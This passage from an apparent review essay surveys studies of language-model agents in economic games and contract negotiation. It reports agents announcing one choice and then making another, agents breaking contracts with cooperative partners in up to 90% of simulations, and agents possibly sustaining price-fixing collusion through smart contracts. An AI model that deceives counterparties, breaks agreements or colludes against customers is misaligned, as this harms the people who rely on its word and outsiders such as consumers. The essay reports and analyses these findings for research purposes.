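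In the cases with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan. The model generated that plan as text, so it may not reveal what produced the decision. Breaches were not always selfish. In a game where diners split the bill, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off.

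When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as nonbinding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A contract that a program enforces removes this misunderstanding, because it no longer matters whether each agent considers its word binding.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a business contract. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering agreement and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production. Prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The supplier knows more than the customer about these risks, and either can break the agreement.

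Such a contract is hard to value because it is only text. Sajja and colleagues translate it into a condition on everything that happens during the simulation. A party complies if it follows a plan that will meet the condition with high probability, assuming the other party does its part. The contract's value to each party is what that party can expect to earn if both comply for as long as the other does. Before anyone breaks a contract, this method can show that it is impossible to fulfil or that it harms one of the parties.

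The agents negotiated well when little was uncertain. In one highly uncertain setting, only 3 of 9 pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. A simple program that started with a high demand and gradually lowered it did better. Agents rarely included terms for what should happen if something went wrong unless the prompt asked for them.

The agents then broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of simulations, depending on the agent and the setting. They kept doing so when the contracts became easier to fulfil, so inability was not the main reason. Instructions not to break the contract, or incentives like those an institution might provide, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned considerably less. An owner who wants the highest profit would have a reason to leave those instructions out, and the other side cannot easily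 check for them.

### Cheaper bargaining and collusion

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, is named for the possibility that AI agents will sharply reduce the bargaining costs that Coase described. In Wyse and colleagues' summary, self-interested agents could then make highly efficient agreements tailored to each situation.

The experiments support part of this hope. Agents in CT-Bench accepted a contract 86% of the time within eight turns of negotiation, and they can work out terms with little effort that might take two people an afternoon. If small deals currently fail because the paperwork costs more than the deal is worth, agents could make many of them possible.

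Other obstacles would remain even if negotiating were free. A seller could still hide a low cost, two sides could commit to incompatible demands, and a person could stay out of an agreement to free-ride on it. An agent may even do all three better than its owner. Checking and enforcing a contract would also remain expensive when it concerns something a program cannot observe, such as the quality of a catered meal.

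The costs that Coase described also hinder harmful agreements. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation is not always socially desirable, and give collusion as an example. Their own traveler's dilemma illustrates the concern. They describe the players as two sellers setting prices, and full cooperation means that both charge the maximum. Buyers do not appear in the game, so their losses do not affect the score. The models saw only numbers and payoffs, so the experiment does not show whether they would knowingly fix prices.

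The earlier example of two Cournot firms shows how much outsiders can lose. Restricting output together raises the firms' joint profit by 2.8, from 22.2 to 25, but cuts their customers' gain by 9.7, from 22.2 to 12.5. The customers' gain is how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did.

A contract that both firms sign can sustain that agreement, although unilateral promises could not. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to fix prices, which is one reason cartels fall apart, but two agents that put deposits into a smart contract would not need a court. However, a written contract leaves evidence for investigators, whereas firms that merely learn to follow each other's prices may leave none.

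Customers could in principle use their own agents. Since they stand to lose 9.7 and the firms gain only 2.8, they could pay the firms more than 2.8 not to sign and still come out ahead. But each customer would prefer the others to pay, even if agents make negotiation cheaper.
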